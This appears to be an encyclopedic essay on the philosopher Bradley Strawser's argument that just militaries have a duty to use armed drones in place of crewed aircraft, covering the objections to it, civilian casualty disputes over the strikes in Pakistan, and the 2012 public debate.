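# Bradley Strawser on the ethics of drones and remote killing

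## Armed drones, just war theory and Strawser's career

Bradley Jay Strawser is an American philosopher who works on the ethics of war. He teaches serving military officers at the US Naval Postgraduate School (NPS) in Monterey, California. His best-known paper, "Moral Predators" (2010), argues that a military fighting justly has a duty to use drones in place of crewed aircraft wherever the drones work as well. A drone, or uninhabited aerial vehicle (UAV), is an aircraft with no one on board. The drones in this debate carry missiles or bombs, and a human pilot flies them remotely, often from another continent. The paper makes a fairly abstract argument about risk, but it came out amid controversy over drones, in the year when American drone strikes in Pakistan peaked.

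### Flying and firing a drone around 2010

Most of the argument concerned two American aircraft, the Predator and the larger Reaper. The Predator was small and slow. The U.S. Air Force's fact sheet *MQ-1B Predator* (about 2010) lists a 115-horsepower engine, a cruising speed of around 84 miles an hour and two laser-guided Hellfire missiles. The Predator began as a reconnaissance aircraft, and the Air Force added the missiles only in 2002. Its sensor turret made it useful, combining infrared and daylight cameras with a laser that marks a target for the missile to follow. The Reaper entered service in October 2007. The U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9 Reaper Fact Sheet* (2020) lists a cruising speed of around 230 miles an hour and a load of up to four Hellfires, along with guided bombs. The Air Force has since retired the Predator.

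Each drone had a crew of two, a pilot who controlled the aircraft and commanded the mission and a sensor operator who worked the cameras and weapons. A mission coordinator joined them when needed. They sat in a ground control station, which could be almost anywhere under an arrangement the Air Force calls remote split operations. A crew at an airfield near the fighting launched the drone by direct radio link. A second crew in the United States then took over by satellite, flew the mission and fired any weapons, and the forward crew landed the aircraft. Many of the American crews worked in Nevada. In *Zeroing in on Drones*, an article in his university's magazine, UConn Today, Strawser said that such a pilot might fight for a day and then go to a school meeting, which he called a "weird cognitive dissonance".

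The Pentagon's drone fleet grew from 167 aircraft in 2002 to nearly 7,500 in 2010, according to the Congressional Research Service's report *U.S. Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2012). The total overstates the armed force, since more than 5,300 of those aircraft were Ravens, which are small surveillance planes, and only 215 were Predators or Reapers. The report lists two advantages of drones. They remove the risk to a pilot's life, and their flight time isn't limited by a pilot's physical endurance. Long flight times mattered a good deal in Iraq and Afghanistan, because finding a target among civilians meant watching for a long time and then striking quickly.

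In 2005 the Predator drone had 20 serious accidents per 100,000 flight hours, compared with 4.1 for the F-16 fighter, though the Air Force put the Predator's rate for 2009 at 7.5. Reliability matters to Strawser's argument because the duty to use drones that he defends applies only where a drone does the job as well as a crewed aircraft. The pilot's safety matters even more, because Strawser's principle of unnecessary risk forbids anyone who orders others to pursue a good goal from exposing them to lethal risk that does not help achieve it.

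A Predator could hold its course on autopilot, but it could not choose whom to kill. Writers on military robotics use three terms to describe how much control people have over a weapon's attacks. A weapon has a human *in the loop* when a person decides on each attack, as the crew of a Predator or Reaper did. It has a human *on the loop* when it selects and attacks targets by itself, but a supervisor watches and can call it off. Some warships have guns that shoot down incoming missiles this way because a sailor would react too slowly. The human is *out of the loop* when nobody can intervene after launch, as with a munition that circles over an area, out of contact, and dives on any enemy radar it detects.

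An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without a further human decision, so the term covers both the second and third arrangements. A drone can fly autonomously without being an autonomous weapon. The Congressional Research Service describes the Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone, as already autonomous, but the aircraft carries no weapons. Strawser has treated autonomous weapons as a separate moral problem from that of piloted drones.

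### Two campaigns with the same aircraft

By 2010 the United States was using armed drones in two different ways. In Afghanistan, as in Iraq, the armed forces flew them as part of a recognised war, much as they flew other strike aircraft. In Pakistan, with which the United States was not at war, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) ran its own campaign. Type Investigations' *Covering Obama's Secret War* (2011) notes that officials routinely released information about strikes in Afghanistan, while the CIA's campaign was much harder to report on.

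The CIA campaign was one of targeted killing, the deliberate killing of selected people who are not in custody. It began with a single strike in Yemen in 2002. Zenko (2014) dates its start in Pakistan to 17 June 2004, when a Hellfire missile killed the Taliban commander Nek Mohammed. In *Drone Wars*, his testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, Peter Bergen (2013) counted 54 strikes in Pakistan in 2009 and a record 122 in 2010. Strikes in Yemen resumed under President Obama and reached at least 46 in 2012.

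The targets changed as the numbers rose. Bergen found that only 2 percent of the people killed by drones in Pakistan up to April 2013 were confirmed militant leaders. Many of the others died in "signature strikes", in which the CIA attacked groups of men because their behaviour looked suspicious, without knowing who they were.

Counts of civilian deaths vary widely by source. The New America Foundation, the think tank where Bergen worked, counted 16 to 21 civilians killed in Pakistan in 2010, plus 38 to 50 people it could not classify. *Pakistan*, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's strike-by-strike record of the same year, gives 89 to 197 civilians. The think tank relied on press reports, which drew largely on Pakistani officials and local villagers, and it listed a dead person as a militant if two or more outlets did so. The Bureau also used field research and court papers.

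Reports of one strike in North Waziristan, on 8 January 2010, show how much accounts can differ. Some early reports described the dead as militants. A lawyer later named four of them as civilians, including a schoolteacher, and a three-year-old girl in the next house was also reported killed. A Pakistani government document obtained by the Bureau listed six dead, four of them "non-local". It is hard to be confident about any civilian total built from such cases, though the Bureau's lowest figure is still more than four times New America's highest.

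Legal critics at the time objected to where targeted killings happened as much as to how many there were. Philip Alston (2010), in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, warned the United Nations that targeted killing policies had blurred and stretched the limits of the applicable law. Fisher (2010) reported that Alston accepted such killing may be lawful in an armed conflict, against fighters or civilians who take a direct part in combat. He objected that states increasingly did it far from any battlefield.

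Strawser has made a similar distinction. Shortly before finishing his doctorate in 2012, he told UConn Today that the CIA's strikes raised worries about national sovereignty and about due process for the people killed. His examples of justified use were Poland defending itself against the German invasion of 1939, had it owned drones, and Kuwait defending itself against the Iraqi invasion of 1990. So the paper's conclusion about drones in a just war applies to the strikes in Pakistan only with a further argument that those strikes were just.

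### What makes killing in war permissible

Just war theory concerns when and how states may fight. Its two main parts are *jus ad bellum*, the rules on going to war, and *jus in bello*, the rules on conduct during war. Under *jus ad bellum*, a state needs a just cause, such as defence against invasion, and war must be a last resort that does not do more harm than the cause can justify. The chief rules of *jus in bello* are discrimination, which requires soldiers to attack only legitimate targets, not civilians, and proportionality, which forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive for the military gain.

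Suppose Kuwait had owned armed drones in August 1990, and a Kuwaiti drone pilot spotted an Iraqi ammunition truck beside an occupied block of flats. Kuwait is defending itself, so its resort to war is just. Firing at the truck satisfies discrimination because the truck is a legitimate target, whereas firing at the flats to frighten people would violate it. But if the explosion would bring down the building and kill forty residents, the harm would be disproportionate to the value of destroying one truck, and the pilot would have to wait until the truck drove on.

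Suppose an Iraqi pilot in the same war hits only Kuwaiti tanks on an empty road. He breaks no rule of conduct, but he kills people who are defending their country against an unjust invasion. Does he do anything wrong?

The traditional view is that soldiers are morally equal: whatever the cause, combatants on each side may kill combatants on the other. Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) is the classic modern defense of this position. On this view, the leaders who start an unjust war are to blame for it, while the soldiers are often conscripts who know only what their government tells them. Soldiers on both sides threaten each other, and by doing so they lose the right not to be attacked. The view also has a practical basis, because nearly every army believes its cause is just, and both sides have a reason to keep rules of conduct only if those rules bind them equally.

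Revisionists, whose central text is Jeff McMahan's *Killing in War* (2009), think the pilot does do wrong. On this view, posing a threat is not enough to make someone lose their rights. If a bank robber draws a gun and the guard draws too, the guard threatens the robber, but the robber gains no right to shoot. Whether someone may be attacked depends on liability, meaning that they have lost the right not to be attacked, for instance by being responsible for an unjust threat. The Iraqi pilot is responsible for such a threat and the Kuwaiti tank crews are not, so they may kill him but he may not kill them.

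Because the view ties liability to responsibility, it has awkward consequences. A frightened nineteen-year-old conscript may bear very little responsibility for the war he is in. A munitions worker or an enthusiastic voter may have contributed more to an unjust war than some of the soldiers did, so revisionists have to explain why soldiers may not attack such civilians too. They usually reply that these contributions are too slight or too remote. Many of them would also leave the law unchanged, because no court can settle during a war which side is in the right, and a law that stripped one side's soldiers of protection would be abused at once. This is a serious reply, but those who give it concede that the deeper morality of war cannot directly guide the people fighting.

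Strawser works on the revisionist side of just war theory. In 2013 he contributed a chapter on revisionist theory in the real world to a handbook on war, and his short book on the killing of Osama bin Laden follows the same pattern of argument. According to the book's summary on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, bin Laden was liable to be killed in defence of innocent people because he was responsible for unjust threats.

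The choice between the two views matters for the ethics of drones. If soldiers may kill one another because each endangers the other, it is unclear why a pilot in Nevada may kill a man on his screen who cannot hurt him. A traditionalist can answer that the man still endangers the pilot's comrades on the ground, but that answer works only where there are such comrades. A revisionist hardly faces this problem, because on that view the man's liability depends on what he is responsible for, not on whether he can shoot back. "Moral Predators" draws on the revisionist view.

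But the permission belongs only to those who fight justly, so the argument does not justify an aggressor's drone strikes. It also depends heavily on whether the people targeted really are liable to be killed, which is what the CIA was least able to know in a signature strike.

### Strawser's career

Strawser spent eight years on active duty in the US Air Force, for a time as an anti-terrorism officer. According to his Naval Postgraduate School (NPS) faculty profile, he taught philosophy at the Air Force Academy from 2006 to 2008 and at the University of Connecticut from 2008 to 2011, then spent a year as resident research fellow at the Stockdale Center for Ethical Leadership, a military ethics institute in Annapolis, Maryland. He joined NPS in 2012, the year he received his doctorate from Connecticut, and also took up a research post at Oxford for part of each year.

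Strawser wrote "Moral Predators" during his Connecticut years, before he became a Defense Department professor. The Naval Postgraduate School's list of his publications places it in the *Journal of Military Ethics* for December 2010, well over a year before he arrived in Monterey. By his own account, he had started out "ethically suspicious of drones", and his conclusion surprised him.

At the Naval Postgraduate School (NPS), he joined the Defense Analysis Department, which teaches irregular warfare and information strategy. The school's catalogue entry, *Department of Defense Analysis*, describes the department's special operations programme as an 18-month master's course with a thesis. US Special Operations Command sponsors the course, which takes officers from every service and from abroad.

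Strawser's first classes at the Naval Postgraduate School covered critical thinking and ethical decision making, mainly through case studies. In *New NPS Professor Applies Philosophy, Ethics to the Complexities of War*, the school's announcement of his arrival, he described his job as pushing students to take the moral questions of their profession seriously. On cyberwar, he asked students how a computer virus could discriminate between targets and what a country may do in response when it is only fairly sure who attacked it. He now also teaches the ethical analysis of war. As of late 2026, he is a professor and chairs the school's defense analysis department, whose welcome page, *Department of Defense Analysis*, includes his message to students.

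He has published nine volumes, including *Killing by Remote Control* (2013), the collection on drones that he edited; *Killing bin Laden* (2014); *Binary Bullets* (2016), on cyberwar; and *Outsourcing Duty* (2022), written with Michael Robillard. *Outsourcing Duty* is about whether American society exploits its soldiers by leaving them to carry the moral weight of its wars. Like the drone paper, it concerns what a country may fairly demand of the people it sends to fight. In 2020 a start-up asked Strawser and his co-authors to help design terms of sale for drones that buyers could arm, and they published the results as a case study in 2025.

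## The 2010 argument for a duty to use drones

"Moral Predators" builds on the principle of unnecessary risk. Jenkins (2014), in *The Ethics of Drone Strikes*, illustrates it with a police department that owns a bomb-disposal robot and wrongly sends in a human officer anyway. The argument can be set out like this:

1. Anyone who orders others to pursue a good goal must not, other things being equal, expose them to lethal risk that does not help achieve it.
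2. A just military action is a good goal, and soldiers carry it out under orders.
3. A pilot in a crewed aircraft runs a lethal risk that a distant drone pilot does not.
4. Where a drone can do the job without a significant loss of capability, the risk to the pilot in the cockpit does not help achieve the goal.

Strawser concludes that, other things being equal, a military must use a drone instead of a crewed aircraft for any just action that the drone can carry out without a significant loss of capability.

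### The principle and the duty

The first premise is a short version of the principle, which Olsthoorn (2022) quotes in full in *Killing from a Safe Distance*. The principle begins "If X gives Y an order to accomplish good goal G", so it applies only to people who give orders for a good purpose. Other things being equal, X must then pick a method that is just, leaves the world no worse off and does not endanger Y's life. However, X may put Y's life in danger if this helps achieve the goal "in some way that cannot be gained via less risky means". For example, an officer may order soldiers to storm a building if nothing safer will free the hostages inside.

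Strawser applies this to aircraft two pages later. The philosopher Erich Riesen quotes the resulting duty in the Blog of the APA's *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022). For "any just action taken by a given military", that military must use drones instead of crewed aircraft if it can do so "without a significant loss of capability". Olsthoorn quotes a blunter version from Strawser: "we are obligated to employ UAV weapon systems". Strawser reaches this version by adding that drones protect pilots without interfering with their ability to act justly. Many of his critics deny that claim, so the conditional version is easier to defend.

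### A worked example

In the earlier example of Kuwait's defence against the Iraqi invasion, suppose a commander wants to destroy Iraqi ammunition trucks and can send either crewed jets or drones. Each row of the table gives the results of 1,000 strikes, using numbers invented for illustration.

| Case | Trucks destroyed (jet / drone) | Civilians killed (jet / drone) | Pilots killed (jet / drone) | Duty to use drones? |
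|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drones work as well as jets | 900 / 900 | 50 / 50 | 2 / 0 | Yes |
| Same strikes, unjust war | 900 / 900 | 50 / 50 | 2 / 0 | No |
| Drones kill many more civilians | 900 / 900 | 50 / 90 | 2 / 0 | No |
| Drones kill one more civilian | 900 / 900 | 50 / 51 | 2 / 0 | Unclear |
| Drones destroy far fewer trucks | 900 / 600 | 50 / 50 | 2 / 0 | No |
| Drones destroy slightly fewer trucks | 900 / 890 | 50 / 50 | 2 / 0 | Probably |

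When drones work as well as jets, the commander who sends jets loses two pilots and gains nothing. The chance of losing a pilot on any one strike is only 1 in 500, but even a small risk of death needs some reason.

If an Iraqi commander had the same aircraft, the principle would not apply to him, because his goal is not a good one. He should call off the strikes, not carry them out with jets.

If drones would kill forty more civilians than jets, the duty lapses, because saving two pilots that way makes the world worse and probably wrongs the civilians killed. The case is harder if drones would kill only one more civilian. Someone who only counts lives would still send the drones, while someone who thinks soldiers accept dangers that civilians do not would send the jets. The principle includes no way to weigh pilots' lives against civilians' lives, so it can't settle this case.

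If drones miss 300 trucks that jets would have hit, the pilots' risk achieves something and the commander may ask them to take it. The argument has a gap when drones miss only ten trucks out of 900. That is hardly a significant loss of capability, so under the conditional duty the commander must still use drones. But the principle allows lethal risk whenever it helps achieve the goal in a way that safer means cannot, and the jets would destroy ten more trucks. The duty therefore requires more than the principle supports. Strawser needs a further premise, presumably that the gain from a risk has to be worth the risk. Most people would accept this premise, though it turns a ban on pointless risk into a judgement about how much military success justifies risking a pilot's life.

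The phrase "other things being equal" can be read in two ways. On a strict reading, the duty applies only when a drone and a jet are equal in every respect except danger to the pilot. This duty is very hard to deny, but it would rarely apply in a real war. On a looser reading, the pilot's safety is a pro tanto reason, one that always counts but that other reasons can outweigh. Strawser seems to intend the looser reading, since Riesen quotes him as calling the principle strong but open to being "overridden". On that reading, whether a military must use a drone in a particular case depends on how strong the opposing reasons are.

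Most objections to drones amount to claims that other things are not equal. Strawser answers six objections. One is that drones will lead to autonomous weapons, and another, the asymmetry objection, is that killing people who cannot hit back is unfair. These two raise separate questions. The other four concern civilians, drone crews, targeted killing and the decision to go to war.

### Telling fighters from civilians

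Strawser thought the technology had largely removed the risk that a pilot who sees the ground only through a camera might mistake a farmer for a fighter. According to the *Review of Strawser's "Moral Predators"* (2024), a post on the blog The Other Side of History, he argued that drones can aim more accurately because they fly lower than crewed aircraft, and that crews could keep steering some missiles after firing them. He also cited casualty figures from the political scientist Avery Plaw showing far fewer civilian deaths for each fighter killed by drones than by conventional forces.

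Plaw, Brian Glyn Williams and Matthew Fricker counted the CIA's strikes in Pakistan and the deaths they caused. Farhat Taj described their method in a column for Pakistan's Express Tribune in May 2010. They compared press reports of each strike, preferred the most detailed and recent accounts, and used the lowest plausible number of militants. They counted all women and all children under 13 as civilians and put anyone they could not classify into a separate group. Up to 1 April 2010, they found 127 strikes and 1,247 deaths: 963 militants or suspected militants, 44 confirmed civilians and 240 unknown.

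The ratio is about 22 militants for every civilian if the unknowns are left out, and 3.4 if they are all counted as civilians. The Jamestown Foundation's *New Light on the Accuracy of the CIA's Predator Drone Campaign*, which the three published that November, concluded that the strikes had a better record than ground operations in the area or targeting campaigns elsewhere. By then the civilian count had risen to 68, or 4.95 percent of the dead, according to The Long War Journal's *The debate over civilian casualties from drone strikes continues* (2010).

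Taj says the New America Foundation's estimate at the time was 32 percent civilians. The two counts covered the same campaign and used much the same kind of source, but they differed widely, partly because the reports were poor. Journalists rarely entered the tribal areas, as West Point's Combating Terrorism Center noted, and International Crisis Group's *Drones* adds that the Pakistani officials they relied on had a vested interest in reporting too many civilian deaths or too few. Williams himself called the reliance on news reports a "serious limitation", according to Outside the Beltway's *Drone Strikes and Civilian Casualties*.

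The counts also depended on how the dead were classified. The political science blog Duck of Minerva criticised even New America's count, the less favourable of the two, for treating people of unknown status as militants. It cited a strike on 31 December 2009, for which CNN reported two dead and could not say whether they were militants, while the news agency AFP reported three militants killed. Columbia Law School's *Counting Drone Strike Deaths* also warned that press-based estimates might miss a significant number of civilians.

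Even with better counts, a ratio of militants to civilians killed measures discrimination, not proportionality, as Duck of Minerva also pointed out. It leaves out how much the dead fighters mattered to the war. Strawser's duty also depends on whether a jet would have done worse than a drone against the same target. A better ratio for drones than for an army offensive through a town doesn't show this, because the offensive is a different task from firing a missile at a car. Later official figures hardly helped, since the American data for strikes outside war zones did not separate countries or years, as Just Security complained. When newer data seemed to show that drones were less precise than crewed aircraft, Barela and Plaw replied in *The Precision of Drones* that people had misread much of it.

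The rules that crews follow may matter as much as the aircraft. In *Arguments against Drone Warfare* (2016), Harry van der Linden used the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's lowest estimates to calculate that the civilian share of drone-strike deaths in Pakistan fell from about 22 percent in 2009 to 7 percent in 2012 and possibly to zero in 2013. He infers that the United States took too little care at first. In May 2013, President Obama announced a rule requiring "near certainty" that a strike would harm no civilians, and *Double Standards* (2021) credits it with preventing civilian deaths. The rule can't explain the whole fall, because most of it came earlier. But if the civilian share can change this much while the weapon stays roughly the same, Strawser can fairly blame policy for bad strikes only if he also gives it some of the credit for good ones.

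### The strain on distant crews

Critics worry that fighting by day and going home in the evening will wear down drone pilots' will to fight, or that killing by screen will come to feel like a video game and make pilots careless. Strawser replied that safety should make pilots more careful, because someone in no danger has less reason to shoot first and more time to check the target. He added that the military can record everything, so that officers and human rights lawyers could oversee each decision to fire, and that it can station crews nearer the fighting if moving between war and home every day is the problem.

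That last suggestion is in some tension with the principle of unnecessary risk, because crews near the fighting would again face some risk of death. Strawser could reply that steadier crews make fewer mistakes, so the risk helps achieve the goal, but he would need evidence for that.

Van der Linden is also sceptical of the oversight, because dozens of people may watch a strike and he thinks this spreads responsibility so thinly that nobody feels much of it. He draws on the memoir of Matt Martin, one of the first Predator pilots. In 2004 Martin was about to fire at a pickup truck in Fallujah when a man walked towards it. Martin thought of the man as a bonus, "Two for the price of one", and held fire only because his screen froze. Nobody was threatening Martin, but his safety did not make him reflect. A single memoir can't show how common this is, and there is contrary evidence. Olsthoorn cites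 Peter Lee, a former Royal Air Force chaplain who studied British Reaper teams and thought the crew of a low-flying jet might be more detached from its target than a drone crew.

Riesen objects more fundamentally that the principle counts only lethal risk. Soldiers also suffer depression, guilt and post-traumatic stress, and he thinks commanders should avoid needless psychological and moral risk as well. (He uses this to argue for autonomous weapons, which Strawser opposes.) Under this wider principle, the fact that drone pilots don't get shot down isn't enough to justify choosing drones. Jenkins thinks the principle would still favour them, because whatever harm their pilots suffer is surely less than what could happen to people flying in their place. That seems right if a jet sent instead is likely to be shot at. It is much less obvious over a country with no air defences, where a jet pilot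 runs very little risk.

### Targeted killing made easier

Strawser blames the spread of targeted killing on policy, not on the aircraft. A killing that is wrong with a drone would also be wrong with a sniper's rifle. When the killing is justified, the principle supports using whatever method puts the fewest of one's own people at risk.

Olsthoorn finds this separation between a weapon and its use somewhat artificial. A government may send a drone over Pakistan or Yemen when it would never consider sending a crewed jet. The alternative to the drone strike is then no strike, which would kill fewer civilians. This objection seriously weakens any attempt to apply "Moral Predators" to the CIA's campaign, because the duty is to use drones in place of crewed aircraft and doesn't apply where nobody would have sent one.

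Strawser conceded more to a related objection, that local people see drones as cowardly and turn against the side that uses them. His first response was "So be it". But according to the *Review of Strawser's "Moral Predators"*, he then admitted that militaries should not use drones if studies proved that drones made it harder to win people over. A practical finding about public opinion could therefore cancel the duty to use them.

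The evidence from Pakistan is mixed. Researchers at Stanford and New York University concluded that the strikes had turned the public against American policy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Drone strikes in Pakistan have killed many civilians, study says* (2012). But a clear majority of the people from the tribal areas interviewed by a researcher writing for War on the Rocks said that drones killed militants with little harm to anyone else. International Crisis Group warns that people there chose their words carefully because they feared both the militants and the army, so it is hard to trust either result much.

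Public anger may not be the main harm. *The drawbacks of drones* found that civilian deaths from drone strikes in Pakistan had no discernible effect on terrorism, but that strikes that killed militants pushed the surviving militants into cities, where they attacked civilians more often. Strawser's principle forbids means that make the world worse, so applying it requires counting the victims of those attacks as well as the people killed by the strikes.

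### A lower threshold for going to war

One objection to drones is that a government that can fight without losing pilots may fight more often and for worse reasons. Strawser answers that any technical advantage has this effect, because it makes victory more likely. The objection would therefore apply to better tanks and body armour as well. Jenkins adds that a lower threshold for using force is sometimes welcome. A safer way to intervene might have saved many lives in Rwanda in 1994.

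These replies show that drones are not a special case, but the effect could still be harmful. When the public bears no losses, it has less reason to ask whether a war is worth fighting. Van der Linden thinks President Obama announced the 2011 intervention in Libya without asking Congress for authorisation partly because it needed no troops on the ground.

Comparing single strikes also misses this effect. In the worked example, drones save two pilots over 1,000 strikes. Suppose that having drones leads the government to order another 1,000 strikes in a later war that it should have stayed out of. At the example's rate, those strikes would kill fifty more civilians. A commander choosing between a jet and a drone for one strike would not see these deaths, and they are no reason for that commander to send the jet. They could still be a good reason for a legislature to limit the drone fleet or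 require a vote before its use. Strawser defends a duty about which aircraft a military should fly once it owns both, and a country can accept that duty while doubting whether it should buy drones at all.

### Troop protection and "deadly surveillance"

Van der Linden would go further and ban armed drones by treaty, partly because he thinks states that have them are tempted to put their troops' safety above that of civilians. This worry is older than drones. Olsthoorn notes that about 500 civilians died in the Kosovo war of 1999, while NATO lost nobody. The military ethicist Martin Cook observed that flying lower would have been more dangerous but would have made the bombing more precise. Walzer holds that soldiers must take care to spare civilians even at greater risk to their own lives.

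Drones complicate this trade-off because, with no one on board, they can fly low and slowly over a target, which may protect both the pilot and the civilians. Insisting on a crewed aircraft in such a case would endanger more people for the sake of a principle about sacrifice. Van der Linden largely accepts this. He grants that ground troops sent to kill the same people in Pakistan would have caused more civilian deaths, and concludes that troop protection is a danger of drones but does not prove that using them is always wrong.

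His more original argument is about the crew's long surveillance of the target. Cruise missiles also kill without risk to those who launch them, yet they disturb people much less. He thinks drones differ because a crew may follow a man for days or weeks, see him with his family, and then kill him. He compares the crew to a soldier who hides behind a closet door, watches an enemy toss and turn in bed for hours, and then steps out and shoots him. Borrowing from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, he says that one may attack a person only as a threat, but the drone crew has come to know its target as a person and attacks him as a person.

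Van der Linden's main example is Baitullah Mehsud, the leader of the Pakistani Taliban. On 5 August 2009 a drone killed Mehsud on the roof of his father-in-law's house while he was receiving an intravenous drip. His wife, other relatives and seven bodyguards died with him. Van der Linden thinks this was wrong even apart from the relatives' deaths, because Mehsud was then a patient in his family's care. He would not find it inherently wrong for a drone to kill Mehsud at a meeting with his lieutenants or on a visit to a bomb laboratory.

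If he is right, such a strike is unjust, and saving pilots' lives could not make it a duty. But a revisionist has a good answer, which is that Mehsud was liable to attack because he was responsible for planning murders, and he was still responsible while lying on a roof. The deaths of his relatives are a much stronger objection to the strike, but that objection would be just as strong if a jet had fired the missile.

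The argument also has the awkward result that a crew would avoid the wrong van der Linden describes by taking care not to learn about its target as a person. Such a crew would probably kill the wrong people more often, because crews find out whether a man is a fighter and whether there are children in the house by watching for a long time.

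## The public dispute of 2012, the 2013 book and killing without risk

On 2 August 2012 the Guardian profiled Strawser, by then an assistant professor at the Naval Postgraduate School, and quoted him as saying of drones, "It's all upside. There's no downside." According to Drone Wars UK's *Reflecting on the recent rash of writing on morality and drones* (2012), he admitted in the interview to a "gut feeling that there's something odd" about such one-sided killing. But he compared the drone pilot to a police officer who wears a bulletproof vest in a shoot-out with bank robbers. He also rejected the complaint that killing without risk degrades valour. Drone Wars UK, a group critical of armed drones, answered that few opponents make the argument about valour, and that most worry that attacks become easier to order when nobody on the attacking side can die.

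Strawser said the profile had misrepresented him, and the Guardian printed his reply on 6 August. He called his claim about drones "entirely conditional: they should be used only if the mission is just", as a reader quoted him under Bertram's *Philosophy, drone strikes, and conditional arguments* (2012). He said that if American policy was unjust, using drones to carry it out was wrong, even where another weapon would have done more harm. He added that nothing he had said endorsed the policy of targeted killing.

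This fits the 2010 paper, in which the duty covers only just actions. But the reply left less open than the word "entirely" suggests. Strawser's argument justifies flying a drone in a real war only if the mission is just and the drone does about as well as the alternatives. He took no position on whether American missions were just, but he did write that the "best empirical evidence" favoured drones over crewed aircraft on similar missions, both for precision and for sparing bystanders. Someone who already thought the American campaign just could fairly read the column as a case for using drones in it.

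### Conditional arguments in public

In a post for the group blog Crooked Timber, the political philosopher Chris Bertram accepted the logic that if the condition is false, the conclusion doesn't follow. But he was uneasy about the effect of such an argument outside academic philosophy. A listener hears that drones are justified if they reduce civilian deaths, and then someone with an interest in the matter supplies evidence that they do. By then the listener is already inclined to agree, while the philosopher can say that the facts were someone else's job. Bertram also complained that the main evidence for the drones' precision in Strawser's paper was an Israeli arms manufacturer's brochure. That is too harsh if he meant "Moral Predators", which also cites Plaw's casualty figures, though those figures had problems too.

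Bertram wondered whether hearing a conditional argument makes people more likely to believe its conclusion. Another commenter, Jonathan Jenkins Ichikawa, pointed out that sometimes it should. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50 percent chance that drones spare civilians, and a 50 percent chance that sparing civilians would be enough to justify them. If nothing else could justify drones, the reader should be 25 percent confident that they are justified. An argument that establishes the second point should raise this to 50 percent, even though the reader has learned nothing new about drones. Bertram's worry applies better to a reader who becomes 90 percent confident after forgetting that the conclusion depends on drones sparing civilians. Bertram acknowledged that he had no evidence of how often this happens.

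Other critics thought the abstract question was worthless on its own. The Foreign Policy Association's *The Morality and Effectiveness of US Drone Policy* argued that moral questions about drone strikes mean nothing apart from the policy behind the strikes, and that Strawser's post at a military school made his silence on that policy more troubling. Strawser responded in the essay "More heat than light" (2012). TRANSCEND Media Service's *When Philosophers Join the Kill Chain* held that the profile had, if anything, understated the problems in his papers. A commenter on Bertram's post said officials can use the argument to tell anti-drone campaigners that the weapon isn't the real problem, since it would be fine in some possible world.

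But a conditional argument can also be used against a government. Another commenter, Derek Bowman, suggested that it is useful because it shows what would have to be true for drone strikes to be justified, so people can see how far actual practice falls short. Anyone who accepts Strawser's argument has a reason to object to signature strikes, for instance, and he had himself raised worries about the CIA's campaign earlier that year. So the charge that he was endorsing the campaign is wrong. A fairer criticism is that he stated his condition clearly but did little in the Guardian to help readers judge whether the United States was meeting it.

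### *Killing by Remote Control*

*Killing by remote control*, which Strawser edited, came out the following year (Strawser, 2013). He told the Naval Postgraduate School that most books on drones dealt with the law or American policy, and that he wanted one about the moral questions behind this form of warfare in general. He brought together philosophers, political scientists and legal scholars, and had to change some chapters as the public debate shifted. The book has eleven chapters by twelve authors and a foreword by McMahan. Two of the chapters concern autonomous weapons.

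In his introduction, Strawser separates the question of whether killing by remote control is wrong in itself from the question of whether states' actual use of drones raises moral problems too serious to overcome. His contributors disagree on both. In an exchange with Plaw, the Israeli philosopher Asa Kasher argues that an army may use drones to protect its soldiers even if more civilians die as a result. He thinks current humanitarian law is biased towards civilians. The principle of unnecessary risk leaves this trade-off between soldiers' safety and civilian lives unsettled, and many readers will find Kasher's answer alarming.

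van der Linden (2015), in *Killing by Remote Control*, a review of the book, praised it for looking beyond targeted killing and concluded that it had moved the debate forward. He faulted it for saying too little about the spread of drones to other countries, their use by the military at home, and what else the money might have bought. He also thought Plaw's chapter on casualties in Pakistan left out the people whom drones wounded or traumatised by flying constantly overhead. Zack Beauchamp and Julian Savulescu argue in their chapter that drones could make humanitarian intervention easier, because voters dislike risking their own troops to save foreigners. Van der Linden replied that drones would probably have been of little help against a genocide like Rwanda's, and that the chapter avoids the difficulty by using Libya as its example. This also weakens the use that Strawser and Jenkins make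 of Rwanda, since a safer weapon lowers the cost of intervening only if it can do the job.

### Riskless killing and self-defence

The longest-running argument in the book is about the asymmetry objection to killing people who cannot hit back. The objection is older than armed drones. In 1999, during NATO's bombing campaign over Kosovo, Walzer wrote, "You can't kill unless you are prepared to die."

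McMahan (2012), in *Foreword to Killing by Remote Control*, finds Walzer's passage obscure. If Walzer meant that NATO was treating Serbian soldiers' lives as expendable and its own soldiers' lives as precious, McMahan replies that nearly every soldier who shoots at an enemy does the same. If Walzer meant that soldiers may not make themselves safer by shifting danger onto civilians, McMahan largely agrees, but says this is no objection to drones that endanger civilians less. He makes exceptions for some civilians, who may be liable to harm because they collaborated in the wrongdoing, and for people rescued by an intervention, who may have to share some of its risks.

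Walzer's other writing suggests that he never opposed riskless killing as such. He sympathizes with the poet Robert Graves, who declined to shoot a bathing enemy soldier, but as Olsthoorn notes, Walzer thinks the rules of war do not require such restraint. Olsthoorn also notes that when Walzer restated the duty to take care of civilians in 2009, he left out the earlier requirement that soldiers accept risks to themselves. In *Just & Unjust Targeted Killing & Drone Warfare*, Walzer (2016) holds that the moral limits on killing are the same whatever the weapon. He worries that drones are so easy to use that governments relax those limits, as he thinks the United States did.

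The legal scholar Paul Kahn gave the objection its most systematic form in *The Paradox of Riskless Warfare* (2002). As McMahan sets it out, the argument begins from a version of the traditional view, on which soldiers on both sides are morally innocent and may kill one another only in self-defence. If one side faces no danger, its soldiers have nothing to defend themselves against. Kahn concludes that such warfare must become policing, with different rules of engagement and different institutions to control the use of force.

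In 2010 Strawser denied that a just fighter owes an unjust one a fair fight. He relied on McMahan's revisionist view, under which a Kuwaiti pilot in 1990 could rightly have flown a drone from safety in Saudi Arabia against the invading Iraqi tank crews. He also denied that drones are anything new, writing in a line Jenkins quotes that they continue "a long historical trajectory of removing a warrior ever farther from his foe". Drone Wars UK dismissed his comparison of drone pilots with police officers without giving a reason. One reason is that a police officer normally has to arrest a robber if he can. If drone pilots are like police, critics can ask why they should not follow police rules, which is close to what Kahn wanted.

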